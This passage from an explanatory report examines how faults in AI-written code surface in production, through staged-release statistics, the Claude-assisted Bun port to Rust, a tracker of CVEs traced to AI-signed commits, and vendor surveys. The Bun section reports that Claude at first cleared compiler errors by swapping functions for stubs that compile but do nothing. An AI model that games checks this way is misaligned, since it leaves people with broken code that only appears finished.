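These histories also don't record whether anyone ran the code. If the shop merges the card function but keeps it switched off, no customer can be charged twice, and no developer will have a reason to change the line. In a study of retention, that function would look as reliable as one that had handled a million payments.

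## Production incidents, field vulnerabilities and surveys

Logs, page load times and complaints can show the shop's operators how code behaved when customers used it, which a version history can't. Each of these signals reveals some faults but misses others.

| Signal | What it could reveal at the shop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error log | The provider sends a reply in an unexpected format, and the charge stops with an error. | A wrong sales total |
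| Response times | The order page takes four seconds during a holiday sale. | A fast page that shows the wrong price |
| Comparison of user groups | Customers with the new version leave more orders unpaid than customers with the old one. | A fault that affects too few customers to change the average |
| Customer complaint | Someone finds two charges on a bank statement. | An undercharge |
| Outside security researcher | Someone reads a stranger's order by typing its number. | A flaw in code that no outsider examines |

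You can spot a failure in the error log with almost no oracle, but you need one to spot a wrong charge. A customer who complains can act as the oracle, since they know how many times they meant to pay.

### What the first stage of a release can detect

In a staged release, operators compare customers who have the new version with customers who still have the old one. If the new version fails on one request in 100,000 and the first stage receives 100,000 requests a day, there will be about one failure a day.

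- chance of at least one failure that day = 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%
- chance of at least one failure in three days ≈ 95%

But the operators may not notice the failure when it happens. Suppose the service also has about 100 ordinary errors a day, such as dropped connections. If these occur independently, the daily count varies with a standard deviation of about √100 = 10, so one extra error would not stand out.

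A longer first stage would help only slowly. After *d* days, the fault has added about *d* errors, while the standard deviation of the total has grown to 10√*d*. The extra errors reach two standard deviations when *d* = 20√*d*, which takes 400 days if the operators already know the ordinary error rate exactly, or 800 days if they have to estimate it from an equally large group running the old version.

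A full release reveals the fault faster. With 10 million requests a day, the fault causes 100 extra errors a day on top of 10,000 ordinary ones, and the excess reaches two standard deviations in four days. By then the fault has caused about 400 requests to fail.

The operators are much more likely to notice the new fault if they group errors by type. If the fault produces a message that has never appeared before, one occurrence is enough to draw attention, and the 63% becomes a fair estimate of the chance of finding it on the first day.

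Error logs do not record faults that raise no error. When the card function charges a customer twice, the log shows two successful payments. Operators would find the double charge only if someone had thought to count orders with more than one charge. Similarly, they would notice the problem with the "pending" reply only if someone tracked how many orders stay unpaid.

The choice of first users matters too. If the shop starts with its own staff, who all have accounts at two local banks, the "pending" reply may never arrive.

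### A port with a million assertions

A 2026 rewrite of Bun, a toolkit for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs, shows which faults can get past unusually thorough checks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is an employee's account of his company's model.

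He wanted Rust because many of Bun's bugs came from mistakes in managing memory, such as using memory after releasing it. Zig leaves memory management to the programmer, while Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

The compiler was the first check, and at one point it reported about 16,000 errors. Claude initially removed some of them by replacing the functions with stubs, which compile but don't implement what the functions are supposed to do. In response, Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

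The reviewers were also Claude, but with separate conversation histories. At least two of them looked for reasons why each change was wrong. In one case, the code gave a library a block of memory to close later, then released the memory immediately. The library would have used the released memory and then released it again. The code compiled, but a reviewer caught the mistake. Sumner gives three examples of such catches, but no total or false-alarm rate.

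The next check was Bun's existing test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so could run against either version. On Linux it makes about 1.39 million assertions in 60,624 tests. Early on, 972 test files failed. By 14 May all the tests passed on every platform, and Sumner merged the port after checking that none had been skipped or deleted. The suite predates the port, so it was less likely to share mistakes that Claude made while translating.

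By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did. The team had fixed all of them, and he explains four.

| Regression | Check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|
| In release builds, live page updates broke in some React projects. | The same update in a release build |
| Bun crashed on UTF-16 text with an odd number of bytes after its opening marker. The old version ignored the last byte. | Such a text, run through both versions |
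| A leftover placeholder cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the limit. | A search for placeholders, or a very large project |
| The package name "oxfmt" appeared on screen as "oxfmtr". | A comparison of what both versions print |

The first regression came from an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. A similar line in the shop's code might look like this:

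```python
assert sales_report.add(amount)
```

Python normally calls `add` and checks that the result counts as true. If someone starts Python with the `-O` option, it skips all assertions, so the sale never reaches the report. Tests don't reveal the fault if they run without `-O` and production runs with it. In Bun, the assertion contained a call that added a file to the list of files to reload. Zig made the call in every build, but Rust's release build dropped the whole line.

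Sumner attributes most of the regressions to code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A reviewer who compares the two versions line by line is likely to miss this kind of fault.

Unlike most projects, the port had an older program that defined the right behaviour. The team could have run both versions on millions of generated inputs and investigated every difference, without having to work out the correct outputs. Sumner doesn't describe such a comparison. After the merge, the team began running Bun's parsers continuously on generated inputs, which had led to around 15 pull requests after 100 billion runs.

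The information needed to find each of the four explained regressions was available before release. Reaching the filename limit with a real project might have taken a lot of work, but the placeholder was marked in a comment as a "stand-in" until a later phase, so a text search would have found it.

The port also removed faults, which need to be weighed against the regressions. In the old version, every build run inside a continuing process leaked about 3 MB of memory. After 2,000 builds the process was using 6,745 MB, compared with 609 MB in the new version. Sumner counts 128 bugs that he could reproduce in the last Zig version and that the new version fixes. The same test suite had not caught those bugs, so it had gaps before any model translated the code.

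### Faults that appeared after wider release

Anthropic included Bun's new version in Claude Code, its coding agent, from 17 June, before the version's public release. Willison (2026) found the version number 1.4.0 in his copy of Claude Code when the newest public version of Bun was still 1.3.14. Sumner reports that the median startup time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

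Prisma, which runs other companies' applications, tried the new version under harsher conditions. Its service can pause a machine and resume it later, which leaves the machine with dead network connections. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer who says the new version handled failures that the old one could not. Anyone who knows about the pause can simulate it outside production. A short program that read the same stored file over and over was enough to reproduce one of the older memory problems.

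The public release followed on 20 August with *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026). About two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) announced fixes for 202 issues and labelled at least 15 of them as regressions in 1.4.0. Six of these regressions show how varied the conditions were.

| Regression in version 1.4.0 | What someone needed to see it |
|---|---|
| On macOS, Bun couldn't find host names served by a VPN. | A Mac connected to such a network |
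| Building an executable failed in a Windows folder opened from Linux. | A Windows computer with its Linux subsystem |
| Requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could time out early. | A short time limit and a fairly slow reply |
| Requests with a custom certificate check each opened a new encrypted connection. | A count of connections |
| A download could lose its end if the server closed the connection during an upload. | A particular order of events |
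| Part of the 3D graphics library three.js stopped with an error. | That library |

The first two are environment faults, and the download fault depends on timing. The extra connections could slow a program without changing its results, so a test that compares only results would pass.

The port may not have caused all 15 of these regressions, so it would be wrong to add them to Sumner's 19 and attribute the total to the port. Bun says version 1.4 also fixed over 2,900 issues, and it added many features. Any of these changes could have caused a regression. The release notes don't identify the cause or who wrote the faulty code.

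Two months of use inside Claude Code evidently hadn't led to fixes for these faults before the public release. Claude Code is a single program and probably uses only part of Bun. If it never loads three.js, its users won't discover that three.js has stopped working, no matter how many of them there are.

Bun's notes for the next version, 1.4.2, describe two further regressions, both from 1.4.1. In one, the tool that packages programs could give two variables the same name. In some programs this caused a syntax error, so builds that used a popular web framework failed to load. In others, the code ran but computed wrong values. The load failure was obvious to users of the framework, and fixing it also fixed the wrong values, which they might not have noticed for months.

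The other regression kept data in memory for longer than necessary. Programs still got the right values, so the only sign was rising memory use. If a web server received 20 requests a second and kept an extra 50 KB for an hour after each one, it would hold an extra 3.6 GB after the first hour. In a test of ten requests, it would hold only an extra half a megabyte, which would look normal.

### Vulnerabilities traced to AI-written commits

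Security faults often become public when someone finds a way to attack a program and reports it, and the flaw receives a number in a public catalogue such as CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). According to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, nobody had tracked how many of these flaws came from AI-written code until a laboratory at the university started counting them. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 such vulnerabilities between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, and it rated 43 of them critical or high.

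Vibe Security Radar starts from public security advisories and uses a version of the SZZ algorithm to trace each fix to the commits that may have introduced the flaw. It then checks those commits for signatures of 40 AI tools, such as a tool's name in the commit message. A language model then examines the fix and assesses whether the AI-signed commit caused the flaw.

The recent entries illustrate such flaws. OpenClaw, which appears several times, is an open-source AI agent that people can control through chat applications.

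| Project | Vulnerability | Check that might have found it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A chat plugin has a list of permitted users, and an empty list admits everyone. | A test with an empty list |
| OpenClaw | Another plugin accepts a display name where it should require a user's ID, so an attacker can use a permitted ID as a name. | A reviewer who asks which values an attacker can choose |
| OpenClaw | The program builds a file path from an outside value, which lets an attacker write to other folders. | A data-flow rule |
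| MyTube | A stranger can become an administrator by registering a passkey. | A test of registration without logging in |
| pdfme | A compressed file expands until the program runs out of memory. | A test with such a file |
| wolfSSL | Someone with physical access disturbs a chip during a calculation and can then compromise secret keys. | Laboratory equipment for this kind of attack |

A simple test or an ordinary analyser might have caught most of these flaws. The last is an exception, because testing for it requires equipment that can disturb a chip in mid-calculation, which few software teams have. The right-hand column was written with hindsight, and the tracker doesn't record which checks each project had used.

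Monitoring would probably not have revealed any of these vulnerabilities before an attack. For example, the plugin works perfectly for an OpenClaw user with an empty list who receives messages only from friends.

The tracker attributes the pdfme flaw to Devin, which also wrote the very large pdfme pull request that distorted the retention figures. If the flaw came from that pull request, some of its long-lived lines were unsafe.

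### Why the count is probably too low

The 78 cases came from 46,831 advisories, but dividing one number by the other gives a meaningless rate. Only about 11,200 of the advisories (24%) had a fix that the researchers could trace back. Even among those, a commit without an AI signature isn't necessarily human work, since many tools leave no signature and developers can remove one.

Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, described an earlier count of 74 cases as a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. He gave the example of OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written. Most traces of AI use are gone, and the team could confirm only about 20 cases. If AI had written the faulty code in all 300, this one project would raise the total from 74 to about 354.

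The tracker's method also excludes closed-source software and flaws that nobody has reported. SZZ has trouble with repairs that only add code, so missing permission checks may be among the hardest flaws to attribute.

Faults can also be wrongly attributed to AI. Git blame can lead to the wrong commit, and the language model that judges the cause can be mistaken. A signature shows only that an AI tool took part in a commit, so a person may have written the faulty line. These errors are probably smaller than the gaps, but nobody has measured either.

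Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that new cases rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. This doesn't establish that AI-written code is becoming less secure. The amount of such code was growing, and the share with signatures may have been growing too. A few heavily examined projects can also dominate the count. OpenClaw, for example, accounts for five of the ten most recent entries in the March list. To compare AI-written code with human code, researchers would need to know how many lines of each were in use and how closely people had examined them.

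### What surveys of engineers measure

Most production incidents never appear in a public database, so several companies have surveyed engineers about them. The best-known figure comes from Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026), which reports that 43% of AI-generated code "still requires manual debugging in production", even after passing quality checks and staging. According to Knowles's *AI code still needs production debugging, report finds* (2026), the survey covered 200 leaders in operations and reliability at large companies in the United States, Britain and the European Union.

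The 43% figure is an average of respondents' estimates, which can be far from the actual share of AI-generated changes that were faulty. Suppose one leader's team ships 10 AI-generated changes and he estimates that 80% needed debugging, while another's ships 1,000 and she estimates 6%. Their estimates average 43%, but if both are right, only 68 of the 1,010 changes, or 6.7%, needed debugging.

The question is also ambiguous, because an engineer may debug a change in production, find nothing wrong with it and trace the problem to a database. Without the same estimate for human-written code, we can't tell whether 43% is unusual.

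The figures have also changed as others repeated them. Dynatrace describes the 43% as a share of "code changes" and credits it to a VentureBeat survey, but VentureBeat had only reported on Lightrun's survey. According to Lightrun's summary, 88% of organisations need two or three deployment attempts to release one AI-generated change. Knowles writes that they need two or three attempts to confirm that an AI-generated fix works, which is a narrower claim.

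New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) surveyed technology leaders. Most rated AI-generated code above human code at review, but 78% reported more incidents after it shipped. The summary's heading for this result, "78% more incidents", could be misread as the size of the increase. Of the leaders surveyed, 62% said their teams confidently ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line.

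The teams may have had more incidents just because they shipped more code, not because the code was worse. The contrast between good reviews and bad results is more interesting, and it fits the experiments in which plausible code passed inspection. But both are opinions from the same leaders, and nobody checked them against the code.

Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports that a large majority of organisations in New Relic's survey had at least one production failure tied to AI code in six months. Even a low failure rate per change can produce this result. If one change in 1,000 causes a failure, an organisation that ships 2,000 changes has an 86% chance of at least one failure. The same reasoning applies to the finding that about three in ten organisations reported new security vulnerabilities.

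Help Net Security also repeats New Relic's claim that AI-generated code causes nearly twice as many critical problems in production as human-written code that colleagues have reviewed, but doesn't explain how the problems were counted. If the AI-generated code got less review, that alone could explain the difference.

Both surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. New Relic and Dynatrace sell monitoring software. Lightrun sells tools for inspecting programs while they run, and its chief executive told SecurityBrief UK that engineering organisations "need runtime visibility". In New Relic's survey, 96% of leaders considered monitoring important for AI-generated code. The leaders may well be right, but a company that runs a survey chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publicise.

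DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, has less obvious reasons to exaggerate. Lightrun cites DORA's 2025 research as finding that "code instability" rose by almost 10%. Lightrun's summary doesn't define instability or give a baseline for the rise, so this second-hand figure can't serve as a defect rate either.

Two other vendors collected counts rather than opinions. ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* describes a study in which CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, compared 320 pull requests with AI involvement to 150 without. The AI group had 10.83 issues per pull request, compared with 6.45 in the other group, and security issues were 2.74 times as common. CodeRabbit acknowledged that it was hard to verify who had written the code. The study counted issues in proposed changes, so it doesn't show how many would have reached users.

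The other vendor, Cortex, came closer to measuring failures in production. ITPro reports that Cortex found 20% more pull requests per author and about 23% more incidents per pull request. If both figures describe the same teams, incidents per author rose by nearly half (1.20 × 1.23 ≈ 1.48), more than the extra pull requests alone would explain. But the comparison covers all pull requests, whether written by people or AI, and other things may have changed at the same companies.

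None of these summaries connects a particular incident to particular AI-written lines. A company could do so from its own records by tracing each incident to the change that caused it and noting whether a model wrote that change. To compare failure rates, it would also need to count the changes that caused no incidents. For example, if 6,000 AI-generated changes caused 12 incidents in a year and 2,000 human-written changes caused 4, both kinds would have failed at the same rate, one in 500.
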